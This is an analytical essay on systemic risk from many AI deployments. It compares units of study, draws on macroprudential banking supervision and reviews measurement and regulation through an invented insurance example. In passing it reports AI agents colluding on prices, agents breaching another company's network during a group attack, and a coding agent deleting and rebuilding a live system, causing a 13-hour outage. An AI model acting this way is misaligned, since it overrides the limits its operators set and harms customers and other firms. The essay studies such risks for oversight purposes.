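Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and work around them, and the gains took nearly 40 years to appear in productivity statistics. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that institutions will have time to adapt, that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI, and that badly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to make business sense.

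The figures on use are now two years old, and the change in code review that He and colleagues measured took a little over two years, not decades. Gradual disempowerment could also happen slowly, although governments would then have more time to respond. Whether markets punish companies for poor control matters more. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that markets did this with self-driving cars, where a crash is easy to trace to the company, but not with social media, where harm is hard to attribute. An underpaid claim is more like the harm from social media, because few customers know what they should have received.

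They also agree that people asked to approve every AI decision tend to become a rubber stamp, and they prefer audits, monitoring and limited permissions. In the insurance example, limited permissions would work without any assessors, but an audit would need either assessors or another AI system, which might share the agent's errors. They consider slow harms such as inequality and democratic decline more important than a takeover by AI, but unlikely to be existential.

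Another objection is that people will remain the legal owners, so shareholders can dismiss directors, and directors can replace an agent that serves them badly. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. One co-author also offered a judgement, though not evidence, in reply to a critic on LessWrong. The co-author could imagine serious disempowerment even if assumptions like these did not fully fail, and expected the denial of legal rights to AI systems to end first.

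Ownership probably protects owners as long as they understand what their agents do and have an alternative. It offers much less protection to the many people who own little. If an insurer had no assessors and only one possible supplier, its directors would have a right they could hardly use.

AI could also help people notice the problem and act on it. A trustworthy adviser might have told the insurer in its fourth year what the end of training would lead to. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI delegates that represent people's interests, and better tools for forecasting and bargaining. But advice can also increase dependence. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models an AI that can only give advice. In its model, a person's reliance on the AI changes over time, so the AI's influence can grow even though its powers stay the same.

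Good advice also doesn't remove the competitive pressure. Suppose the insurer handles 200,000 claims a year and decides to keep the 14 assessors its audit needs. They would judge 14,000 claims without seeing the agent's recommendation, which would measure the agent's errors and keep the assessors in practice. At €80,000 per assessor, this costs €1.12 million a year, or €5.60 a claim. A rival that saves the money can charge slightly less, and its customers will not notice the difference for years. If a supervisor required the same audit of every insurer in the market, none would lose business by paying for it.

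## Which unit to study between the model and the nation

An *intermediate unit* is what an investigator studies between the single model and the nation. A supervisor who makes every insurer in a market pay for the same audit is treating the market as the unit. She could instead study a single insurer, the companies that supply its software, or the booking system where the agents compete for surveyors, and she would find different problems. Researchers have proposed several such units.

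### Four tests for a unit

Four tests help to compare the proposals:

1. An investigator can draw the unit's boundary. Two people working separately would agree on which insurers hold a licence, but probably not on which insurers "rely heavily on AI".
2. Somebody can observe its state, at a bearable cost and soon enough to do something about it.
3. It contains the mechanism of interest. If claims are waiting for surveyors, a study of insurers alone leaves out the cause.
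4. Somebody can act on it, for instance through a rule, a contract or an off switch.

It is hard for a unit to pass all four at once. The world economy contains every mechanism, but nobody can observe it in enough detail or control it. A single model has a clear boundary and a developer who can test and change it, but most of what happens between deployments lies outside that boundary. Military planners also use a middle-scale unit, the campaign, which connects single battles to the aims of a war.

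### One organisation or its whole supply chain

The smallest candidate is the deployed system of agents, human operators and their organisation, which Richard and colleagues place above the model and the agent. In the invented example, the claims director's system consists of her agents, her assessors and the company's rules. Gradual delegation happens within this unit. Richard and colleagues point out that introducing agents changes who decides, who shares information with whom and who knows what, and that these changes affect how well people and machines perform together even if the technology stays the same.

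The system's boundary is less fixed than it looks on an organisation chart. Agents may pick new sources and tools while they run, and subagents may join after testing, so an inventory may be wrong within months. The people in the system are also harder to observe than the technology. Richard and colleagues reviewed testing practices but did not assess whether operators can still supervise such systems, because that would have required experiments with people.

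The fourth test is easier, since one organisation decides whether to use the system. Richard and colleagues want the organisation to keep reviewing that decision while the system is in service, with expiry conditions for the evidence and a named owner for any remaining uncertainty. For example, an insurer could let its approval of automatic payments lapse after six months unless someone renews it based on new evidence.

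A larger candidate is the AI supply chain, the set of components and companies that together produce one application. Neumann and Singh, in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call the combined effect of these components a "cascade". "Supply chain" is the safer name for their unit because "cascade" could be mistaken for a failure that spreads between deployments.

Neumann and Singh imagine a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and a language model writes a therapeutic reply. This process can turn a passing complaint into a high-priority case with a formal report even if no component is defective. They find that most audits examine either the model and single components or the finished application. Auditors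 of the finished chatbot might notice the needless report without discovering which combination of components led to it.

The boundary of a supply chain depends on who is looking. A content-moderation service is one component to the programmer who builds it into an app, several components to the company that runs it, and a complete application to an outside auditor. Typically no party can observe the whole chain, and each controls only its own part. Publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) lets outsiders inspect only the model, and the software around it can remain hidden. Neumann and Singh therefore call for methods that track data and changes across companies.

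To study shared failure, an investigator can follow the chain in reverse, starting from one supplier's document reader and listing every deployment that uses it. The list shows how many deployments could fail on the same day, which the chain behind a single claim would not show.

### Populations of agents and the places where they meet

In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) study networks of language models that use one another's outputs. They distinguish a micro level of two to five agents, a meso level of dozens to hundreds in partly connected groups, and a macro level at which correcting individual agents no longer stabilises the whole system. They propose measures such as the time an error takes to reach half the agents, the proportion of agents that adopt a risky behaviour, and the share of outputs whose reasons nobody can reconstruct from the records.

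Bisconti and colleagues describe the scheme as conceptual and have not yet validated it by experiment. Its three levels are also a poor guide to where a given risk begins. The scheme puts collusion at the macro level, but Anthropic's agents colluded on prices in groups of three to eight.

If the population is defined by contact between agents, an insurer's agent belongs to it when its outputs reach other agents. This definition works well for studying interaction but poorly for studying shared failure, since two insurers may run the same faulty model without exchanging a message. Agents also interact across borders, which is one reason SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has published an essay that treats interacting agents as a matter for international governance.

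Nobody automatically has power over such a population. Bisconti and colleagues suggest building the rules into it, with agents that detect unusual behaviour, rate one another's compliance, and divide the making, interpreting and carrying out of rules among separate roles. One company could do this with its own agents, but five hundred insurers would first have to agree on it. Agents that run on the same model might also overlook the same faults in one another, a weakness Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge.

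A thought experiment can suggest what to look for before anyone collects data. Researchers imagine a society in which every AI system shares one trait. An agent that flatters its user is a small nuisance, but if every adviser in a country flattered its users, people might find it much harder to correct their mistakes. Sometimes the exercise leads to a familiar problem for which auditors and courts already have remedies, such as people exploiting gaps between a rule and its purpose. But a thought experiment cannot pass the first two tests, because an imagined society has no boundary to draw and no state to observe.

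Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, shift attention from the agents to the environment they share. They imagine 100 fishing captains who hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on. The ten return with a catch and the others with nothing, so fewer captains may turn back next time. Making the 90 captains more conscientious would not change the incentive to keep fishing. Bariach and Law regard training safe agents as essential, but they want equally serious work on the conditions and incentives under which agents meet.

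They use "unruly swarms" to mean populations whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody can predict by aligning the agents one at a time. The CBS News article *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?* uses "swarm" more narrowly, for AIs that work together towards a shared goal. The claims agents have no shared goal, so a study that searched only for coordinated groups would miss them, even though they could be an unruly swarm.

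An environment is a good unit to study when somebody operates it. Suppose that 450 of the invented insurers pay valid claims in full, while 50 underpay each one by 5% and charge lower premiums. If a comparison website ranks insurers by premium alone, the 50 gain customers. The website's operator could change this by showing each insurer's payment record next to its price, without changing any of the agents. If insurers only watch one another's public offers, there is no operator to make such a change.

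### How the answer changes with the unit

The sector is the most familiar candidate. Governments already choose priority sectors in their AI plans, and the law defines the boundaries of regulated ones. An insurance supervisor has a list of licensed companies and can demand records from them and impose rules. But she has no authority over most of the garages and software suppliers that insurers depend on. Studies of whole sectors can also be too general. Neumann and Singh note that some analyses of AI in medicine or law enforcement do not examine any particular system in use.

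| Unit | Shared failure | Interaction | Bottleneck | Gradual delegation | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed system | Within one organisation | Among its own agents | In its own procedures | Yes | The organisation |
| Supply chain | Yes, if traced from a component to all its users | Among components | Only delays at suppliers | Little | Each supplier, for its part |
| Interacting population | Only among connected agents | Yes | Little | Little | Often nobody |
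| Shared environment | If the environment itself fails | Yes, where the agents meet | Yes, if they share its capacity | Little | Its operator, if it has one |
| Sector | Yes, up to the sector's edge | Among its firms | Partly, since suppliers may be outside | Yes, including the supply of trained staff | The supervisor |

Suppose a hailstorm brings each of the 500 insurers 40 valid claims. Two hundred of the insurers use the same supplier's document reader, and an update to it that morning causes their agents to reject 5% of valid claims instead of the usual 1%. Somebody later rechecks every decision.

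At one of the affected insurers, the recheck finds two wrong rejections on average. This is unremarkable, because two or more would occur on about one day in 16 at the usual error rate. An investigator who groups the insurers by supplier finds 400 wrong rejections among 8,000 claims, where she would expect 80. She can see that there is a fault and which company has to fix it. The insurance supervisor finds 520 wrong rejections among 20,000 claims, where she would expect 200. She knows that something is wrong but must sort the insurers by supplier to learn what, and her data leave out any banks that use the same reader for mortgage papers.

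All 20,000 cars need a survey, and the region's surveyors can manage 2,000 a day, so the average customer waits until day 5.5. The first insurer to install a fast booking agent gets all 40 of its surveys on day one. An evaluation of that deployment would correctly report a gain of 4.5 days per customer. But once all 500 insurers have the agent, the average is day 5.5 again. The first insurer's customers gained by moving ahead of other insurers' customers, which researchers would detect if they studied the booking system instead of the document reader.

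### How financial supervisors came to watch the whole system

Financial regulators have already had to choose which unit to study. *Microprudential* supervision examines each bank, and *macroprudential* supervision examines the financial system that the banks form. The term "macroprudential" appears in the minutes of an international committee of bank supervisors from the late 1970s, when the supervisors were worried about rapid lending to developing countries.

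Crockett (2000) defined the microprudential and macroprudential aims in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, a speech to an international conference of banking supervisors. He was then general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation of central banks. The microprudential aim is to make the failure of any one institution unlikely, mainly to protect its depositors. The macroprudential aim is to limit the cost to the economy when a large part of the financial system gets into trouble. He compared the system to a portfolio of securities. A microprudential supervisor gives each security separate and equal attention, while a macroprudential supervisor cares about the whole portfolio, and therefore about which securities are likely to lose value together.

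In *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?* (2003), Borio developed the contrast and drew broad conclusions for policy. A later paper by Borio separates two dimensions of the task: how risk in the whole system changes over time, and how it is distributed across institutions at one moment.

Crockett objected to the maxim that the financial system is stable as long as every institution is sound. He thought that following it could lead to too much protection, because an occasional bank failure is no disaster and protecting every bank weakens market discipline. He also thought it could fail to keep the system stable, because the steps that keep one bank sound may harm the rest.

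An invented example illustrates the second objection. Suppose each bank owns assets worth 100 and has capital of 8, the owners' money that absorbs losses, and a rule requires capital of at least 8% of assets. If asset prices fall by 2%, each bank has assets of 98 and capital of 6, so it must sell assets worth 23 to shrink to 75 and comply again. One bank can do this without much effect on the market. But if every bank tries, and prices fall another 5% before anyone finds a buyer, each has capital of only 1.1 left, even though all of them were sound at the start and responded prudently.

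Crockett argued that costly crises begin more often when groups of banks are exposed to the same risk than when one bank's troubles spread to others. He observed that the usual indicators of risk are lowest near the peak of a boom, when asset prices are high and few borrowers default. Banks should therefore build up their defences in good years.

He mentioned several possible tools, including rules on reserves for bad loans, capital requirements, and limits on the size of a loan relative to the value of the property. Spain was the first country to adopt a rule of the kind he had in mind, requiring banks to set aside more in good years. *Building on the counter cyclical consensus*, written during the financial crisis that began in 2007, took Spain's experience as a sign that such rules are feasible and effective. Spain's banks needed a European rescue in 2012, which weakens the claim that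 the rules are effective more than the claim that they are feasible.

Elsewhere the tools came late. Knight (2006), in *Marrying the micro- and macroprudential dimensions of financial stability*, welcomed a stronger macroprudential orientation in the six years since Crockett's speech, but still saw analytical, institutional and political hurdles. The financial crisis began the following year. Regulators widely introduced three tools only after the G20 governments endorsed the approach in 2009: extra capital requirements for the most important banks, a capital buffer that grows during credit booms, and tests of how many banks would fare in the same hypothetical recession. Supervisors had thus known for years that the unit to watch was the whole financial system before they had much power to protect it.

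### What carries over to AI

An essay in Social Europe likens the European Union's AI Act to the supervision of single banks before the crisis, because the Act's rules for the most advanced general-purpose models centre on model evaluation. It also predicts that liability law, which depends on identifying one actor whose action caused the harm, will be hard to apply when thousands of interactions each contribute a little. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Act, which also regulates AI systems by their use and places duties on the organisations that deploy them. But those rules also mostly apply to one system at a time.

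Several of the financial lessons apply to AI deployments. Crockett wanted higher standards for the banks whose failure would cost the economy most. By the same reasoning, a document reader used by 200 insurance companies deserves more scrutiny than one used by two, even if both err equally often. His warning about good years also applies, because a high rate of agreement between staff and an agent may only mean that the staff have stopped checking its work.

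He also distrusted comparisons between peers, which treat the average as correct and so would hide an industry-wide fall in payouts. Adding up the insurers' reports would not be enough either. BIS's *Making macroprudential concerns operational* (2004) raises this problem with the indicators that the International Monetary Fund had proposed for judging countries' financial soundness. They were essentially scaled-up data on single firms, and gave no information about how risks were distributed or how market participants affected one another. Similarly, 500 accurate error rates would not show that 200 of the insurers had the same supplier.

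The financial remedies are harder to copy. Banks report their assets, debts and capital in money, on balance sheets that a supervisor can compare and combine, and capital absorbs a loss whatever its cause. AI deployments have no common balance sheet. Nobody knows how to add the risk of misread hail reports to the risk of false repair prices, or how large a general reserve would cover both. Assessors who can take over the AI's work are perhaps the closest thing to capital, but assessors who know motor claims are little help when a system that handles life insurance claims fails.

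A central bank can also act as *lender of last resort*, creating money within hours and lending it to sound banks that have run short. No institution can produce trained assessors that quickly. If a new version of a model is at fault, its developer can sometimes restore the previous version overnight, which does more than any loan could, but this doesn't help an insurer that has lost the staff to handle claims without an agent.

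Banks need a licence, so supervisors know roughly where the banking sector ends, although unlicensed firms have always done some lending too. AI use has no comparable boundary. Insurers, hospitals and law firms may all use the same model, each with a different regulator or none, and a fault that affects all of these organisations may look minor in each regulator's records.

### The case for acting on the models

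A practical argument for keeping the rules at the level of the model is that only a few companies make the most capable models, while many thousands of organisations use them. A regulator can get to know a few developers well, and whatever those developers fix in a model reaches every deployment of it.

The Hugging Face incident offers some support for this view. Hyperdimensional's *On the loose* stresses that the agents reached another company's network but never moved their own weights off OpenAI's computers. As a last resort, someone could still have located the machines they were running on, which belonged to one company.

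How agents behave in groups also depends partly on their training, which developers can change. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has explained that the company now trains some models alongside other agents, gives them tools for sending messages and encourages them to reach goals together. Better individual behaviour could plausibly have prevented the attack, since every agent in it arguably put its goal above the law. But the agents also cited helping the group as a reason to take part, and that reason would have been absent from a test of an agent working alone.

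Developers can even see patterns that insurers can't. If its contracts and privacy law allowed it to look, a company that runs all 10,000 claims agents on its own computers could notice that the agents all began rejecting hail claims on the same morning.

The argument is strongest for shared failure in a model that one developer hosts, and weaker for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies. It also doesn't settle what happens when agents deal with other people's agents. *Understanding AI* asks whether agents trained to be collaborative could be tricked by other people's agents into working against their own users, and the answer depends on which agents they meet as well as on their training. The developer is poorly placed to help with bottlenecks and gradual delegation, because it cannot hire surveyors and has no say in whether an insurer trains new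 assessors.

Much of the disagreement disappears if regulators can study one unit and act on another. Crockett noted that supervisors' tools have to act on individual institutions, but warned against taking this as a reason to care only about those institutions. A banking supervisor studies the whole system and then changes one bank's capital requirement. An AI regulator could likewise study all the users of a component and then give an order to its supplier, or study a sector and find that the developer is the right company to contact.

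No single unit is suited to studying all four mechanisms. A sector with a supervisor comes closest, because its boundary is clear, the supervisor can demand records, and it is large enough to include both similar deployments and the supply of trained staff. A supervised sector is therefore a sensible place to start, with two additions. Insurers should report their main AI suppliers, so that regulators of different sectors can compare lists and find the components their sectors share. Where agents from different companies meet, the operator of the meeting place should keep its own records, which need not be limited to one sector.

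Schroeder and colleagues, in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, divide the work this way for a different problem, networks of AI-run personas that spread propaganda. They propose some measures for the platforms where the personas appear, others for the models behind them, and an observatory for the system as a whole. The drawback is that each body may assume another is watching. In the hailstorm example, the insurer has the rejected claims, the supplier knows the date of the update, and the supervisor has the authority to order a correction, so somebody has to be responsible for bringing the three bodies together.

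## How to measure effects across many deployments

In the hailstorm example, the insurer, the supplier and the supervisor can find the fault together only if their records can be combined. Somebody also has to gather facts that nobody records, such as how carefully assessors still check the agent. The methods range from watching people in one office to testing a whole industry at once.

### Field evaluation

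The smallest-scale method is to watch people use an AI system for their own work, or for something close to it. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) divides this into six stages. Evaluators ask the people concerned what matters to them, design a test, run it, analyse the results, explain them to decision-makers, and keep monitoring. Each stage produces a document that the next one starts from, so a reader can trace every figure back to the concern that led to it. Holmes and colleagues worked through the first stage for their railway operator.

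*CIRCLE* gives the example of a school that worries teachers will defer to a chatbot. The evaluators call this concern "over-reliance" and measure behaviour that would reveal it, such as how often a teacher checks a chatbot-written quiz against the required learning outcomes. They combine this with chat transcripts and pupils' results, and later compare classrooms, schools and districts. The claims director could similarly measure over-reliance by slipping a few wrong recommendations into her assessors' work and counting how many they catch.

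Schwartz and colleagues also want evaluators to recruit people who don't use AI and give their answers extra weight, since a study of adopters alone would miss effects on everyone else. Their classroom example is only an illustration, and they report no field results. They concede that the method is slower and more expensive than automated testing and that many teams could not sustain it alone.

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University, aims to share the cost. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the "testing sandbox" FRAME is building, where thousands of people carry out realistic tasks online with commercial AI systems. They report where they got confused, worked around the AI or gave up. A program runs the same tasks through scripted chats, and the difference between the two sets of results indicates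 how much depends on the users. A transport company could use this method to learn which steps of rerouting freight the AI can do alone and which still need a dispatcher.

FRAME plans to turn these records into indicators that organisations can compare, such as rates of rework and over-reliance. This would improve on separate field studies that each define "rework" differently. However, the participants do stand-in tasks, partly for their own protection. These tasks don't involve real claims that are delayed until a surveyor is available, or responses from competitors' agents, so the sandbox is better suited to studying reliance on AI than to studying interaction or bottlenecks.

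### Usage records and incident reports

Developers already hold more records of real use than any field study could collect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of data that become available after a model's release: where organisations have installed it, how people use the applications built on it, and what harm or other effects follow.

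Anthropic's Economic Index, published since February 2025, draws on conversations with Claude. A program matches each conversation to a work task, and Anthropic publishes only totals. The first edition covered millions of conversations, nearly half of them about software development or writing. A developer could learn from records like these that insurers had begun to send it hail claims, but not whether the insurers paid the right amounts, because that information is in the insurers' files. Each developer also sees only its own customers. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers disclose little about usage overall, so researchers often reconstruct it from surveys, voluntary reports and public registers.

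Another method is to start from reported harms. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor are good evidence that a type of failure can happen, but poor evidence of how often it does. Ziosi and colleagues point out that reporting is voluntary, and that the recorded cases may be those that attracted the most attention rather than the most likely or the most severe.

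Suppose a database lists 20 failures of claims agents in one year and 40 in the next. The count could have doubled because the agents became worse, because there were twice as many deployments, or because people reported 20% of failures instead of 10%. To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know the number of deployments and the share of failures that people report, and the database contains neither.

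### Observation from outside

Outsiders can collect some evidence without anyone's cooperation. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) ask whether investigators could use public information to detect AI systems that operate outside human control. Drawing on 14 expert interviews and earlier research, they list twelve kinds of trace and rate each for feasibility and value. Chat transcripts that users share publicly rate high on both. Purchasing records and regulatory filings, which may show an institution gradually relying more on AI, are easy to obtain but less informative. Unexpected connections to outside computers would be very informative but are hard to detect without a regulator's access.

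In one of their cases, from December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon Web Services was given a routine bug to fix, deleted and rebuilt the live system, and caused a 13-hour outage. Customers could see that the service was down, but they could hardly have told from outside that an agent was responsible.

Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated their methods on real incidents and that many of the most informative traces belong to companies. In insurance, an outsider could watch complaints to the ombudsman or waiting times for surveyors. A sudden change in either would give a supervisor good reason to ask for the insurers' records, though it would not identify a cause.

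### Simulations and stress tests

A simulation takes assumptions about agents, their rules and their connections, and produces a range of outcomes. Sarah Breeden, deputy governor of the Bank of England, wrote to Parliament's Treasury Committee in April 2026 that the Bank is using this method with foreign counterparts. According to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, the work focuses on herding, in which agents behave alike and deepen a sell-off. The Insider's Russian-language report, *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов и другие риски*, adds that the Bank is looking at remedies, such as building public-policy goals into the agents' objectives.

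Researchers can repeat a simulated crisis thousands of times and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with a real market. But a wrong assumption can greatly change the result, as one unmeasured input did in Kohli's simulation of investment agents. For the claims agents in the invented example, a simulation could include a few insurers with hundreds of connections and many with only two. A branching ratio based on averages leaves out that difference.

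In a *stress test*, an authority gives many firms the same severe scenario and asks how each would cope. Suppose the insurance supervisor asks all 500 insurers what they would do if the developer had to withdraw the claims model the day after a hailstorm. Each answers that it would hire ten temporary assessors. The supervisor would approve each plan on its own, but adding them up shows that the insurers need 5,000 assessors and the agencies have only 1,000. In a second round, she tells each insurer to expect only two assessors and asks again how it would cope.

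The Bank of England has begun only two system-wide exercises of this kind, and the second, on private markets, is due to end in 2027. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) reported in October that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the next exercise, although its unnamed sources said the Bank had not decided.

The Bank has firmer plans for its 2027 test of operational resilience. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the test will include threats from advanced AI and examine how financial institutions respond to sophisticated cyber incidents. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which authorities coordinate their responses to several incidents at once. Both plans mainly concern attacks on firms, so a bank could do well in them and still run trading agents that all sell at the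 same moment.

### When a trial counts diverted customers as growth

Researchers usually study whether AI has made anyone better off by comparing firms that use it with firms that don't. This comparison assumes that one firm's use of AI doesn't affect the others. A *spillover*, an effect of a deployment on people or systems outside it, violates that assumption.

Suppose every shop in a city sells 100 items a week, and half of the shops then install an AI sales agent. The users' sales rise to 110 and the non-users' sales fall to 90. A trial comparing the two groups would show a difference of 20 items per shop, but the average shop still sells 100. Each user gained ten sales at the expense of the non-users, and the difference includes those sales twice, once as the users' gain and once as the non-users' loss. Choosing the users by lottery would not help, because it makes the two groups similar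 at the start but doesn't stop them from competing afterwards.

The remedy is to randomise whole markets. If the researchers gave the agent to half of the shops in some cities and to none in others, they could compare average sales per shop between cities, and would correctly find no change. They learn more if they also randomise the share of users in each city. If the agent only moves customers between shops, the results might look like this:

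| Share of shops with the agent | Sales per user | Sales per non-user | Difference | Average per shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 100 | – | 100 |
| 25% | 115 | 95 | 20 | 100 |
| 50% | 110 | 90 | 20 | 100 |
| 75% | 105 | 85 | 20 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | – | – | 100 |

A trial within any one city would find a difference of 20 between users and non-users, however many shops used the agent. Comparing cities shows that non-users lose more as the agent spreads, and that users gain nothing once every shop has it. If the agent also created new sales, the average in the last column would rise with the share of users.

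Crépon, Duflo and colleagues used this design in France to test job-search help for young, educated unemployed people. They randomised the share of job seekers offered help in each of 235 local areas. Those offered help were more likely to find stable work at first, but partly at the expense of job seekers who weren't offered it.

A trial of the fast booking agent in the insurance example would be misleading in the same way. If 250 of the 500 insurers had the agent, their customers would wait until day 3 on average for a surveyor, and the other insurers' customers until day 8. The trial would show a gain of five days, but the average over all customers would still be day 5.5.

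Spillovers can also hide harm, as they may have done at the software company where AI users and their colleagues shared the same reviewers.

Randomising markets makes estimates less precise. Insurers in one region share the same storms and surveyors, so their results are correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, the variance formula for shared failure implies that 25 insurers provide only about as much information as seven independent ones. Many insurers also operate nationally, which makes it hard to keep regions separate. Researchers could instead switch the booking agent on and off for the whole country in randomly chosen weeks. This suits effects that fade quickly, such as queues, but not an assessor's gradual loss of skill.

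### A minimum record for the claims agents

Few insurers would agree to such an experiment, but all of them could keep the same short record. One of the invented insurers handles 200,000 claims a year with 20 deployments, or about 40 claims per deployment on each of 250 working days. The record of one deployment on one day might contain the following:

| Item | Invented entry | What it helps to reveal |
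|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Claims model 4.2, new since 06:00; document reader 7.1 | Shared failure, especially after an update |
| Permissions | Pays up to €2,000 without approval | Gradual delegation, if the limit keeps rising |
| Volume | 40 claims: 32 settled alone, 8 sent to assessors | How many customers a fault could reach |
| Connections | Repair prices sent to 8 other agents; surveyors' booking system | Cascades and congestion |
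| Failures | Blind recheck of 3 claims: 1 wrong | The error rate, and whether errors share a date |
| Human overrides | Assessors changed 1 of 8 recommendations | Whether staff still disagree with the agent |

For all 10,000 deployments, this comes to 10,000 lines a day, which fits in an ordinary spreadsheet. The blind recheck, in which an assessor judges a claim without seeing the agent's decision, is the expensive part. Three rechecks per deployment a day is roughly the audit that would cost the insurer €5.60 a claim. Without them, nobody could tell whether a low override figure meant that the agent made few errors or that staff failed to catch them.

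By sharing the records, the insurers can detect shared faults with fewer rechecks. Suppose 4,000 deployments use the same document reader, and an update raises their error rate from 2% to 5%. Among 12,000 rechecks that day, the supervisor would find about 600 errors instead of 240. With a tenth as many rechecks, she would find about 60 instead of 24, which is still far too large a difference to be chance. For shared faults of this size, the insurers could therefore reduce the cost to about €0.56 a claim. With fewer rechecks, however, a fault at one insurer would go unnoticed for longer, and fewer assessors would stay in practice.

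The record would still leave out people and firms that don't use AI. To detect spillovers, the supervisor would also need the surveyors' waiting times and the payouts and customer numbers of insurers that don't use AI agents.

The record contains no claimants' names, but managers might still use the overrides to rank assessors. Assessors would then have a reason to agree with the agent, so the insurer should count overrides per deployment, not per person. Schwartz and colleagues likewise want monitoring to collect no more data than it needs and to avoid continuous surveillance of individuals.

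Trade secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Competitors could learn from one another's volumes and payment limits, and their agents might use this information to match low payouts. An attacker could use a list of insurers with the same supplier to work out which break-in would affect the most companies. These are good reasons to publish only totals, but not to withhold the details from a supervisor. Ziosi and colleagues mention secure technical environments as one proposal for inspecting AI systems without exposing confidential material. They add that how to protect both the developer's designs and the outside tester's results remains largely unexplored.

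### Who can collect the data and act on it

The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. It must also be able to spread widely along the value chain. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

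The model's provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaches a year later. The Commission can also require a provider to restrict or recall a model.

Although the definition focuses on models, its references to reach and spread bring it closer to the subject, because both are features of a population of deployments. But it probably doesn't cover a misread phrase in hail reports, because that error has little to do with a model's most advanced capabilities, and a simple document reader is not a general-purpose model. The insurance entry in the Act's list of high-risk uses covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, not motor claims.

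A voluntary code of practice details the duties of model providers. Ziosi and colleagues report that it requires monitoring after release and, under specified conditions, independent outside assessors. In February 2026, they described monitoring practices in general as still largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised.

Another EU law already provides part of the minimum record. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to supervisors. The register could help a supervisor find the 200 insurers with the same document reader, but it would not show how often the reader fails or how often staff overrule the agent.

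The UK AI Security Institute, a government body best known for testing advanced models, has a smaller role. In 2024 it opened a grant programme for systemic AI safety, which offered up to £200,000 per project for research on how society can withstand the risks of widely used AI. It can fund better methods, but it has no legal power to demand an insurer's records or stop a deployment.

Financial authorities have gone further in treating AI as a system-wide problem. The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) after the 2008 crisis to monitor risks that cross borders. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, drew attention to the risks of frontier AI in the *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026). Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, quotes his call to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms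 or shared technology dependencies".

The FSB's guidance mostly addresses individual firms. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) describes a non-binding draft that included human approval for high-risk actions, such as large transactions, and suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version from October 2026 recommends twelve practices, four on company-wide governance and eight on managing AI risks from inception to retirement. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the FSB dropped the comparison with employees and now stresses that agents do not reason like humans.

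In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey cited by TechCentral, 52% of financial-sector respondents said they were actively adopting AI agents, although more than half of these were still running pilots. The survey measures how many firms have started, but a supervisor would also need to know what the agents are allowed to do and which suppliers the firms share.

The Bank of England is better placed to find out, because it supervises British banks and insurers and can demand information from them. Its assessment has changed quickly. In early April 2026, its Financial Policy Committee said that firms had not yet deployed advanced AI in ways that posed a systemic risk. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites recent incidents that show how hard it is to control individual agents and "multi-agent dynamics". It also describes deeper interconnections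 through shared technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) adds that the committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions.

Breeden has also signalled a need for rules specific to AI. *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) quotes her as saying that relying on a human in the loop for every action by an agent "is unlikely to be realistic". Requiring approval only for large transactions, as in the FSB's draft, would be more practical, but it would not catch thousands of small errors, which is another reason to collect records across firms.

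Regulators' authority over suppliers is the weakest point. Under Britain's *critical third parties* regime, the Treasury can designate important suppliers to the financial sector, which places them under regulators' direct oversight. In April 2026, the chair of the Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused", while a Treasury minister expected the first designations within the year. If the supplier of a faulty document reader has not been designated, the Bank can order an insurer to stop using the product but cannot order the supplier to fix it.

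## The comparison with the operational level of war

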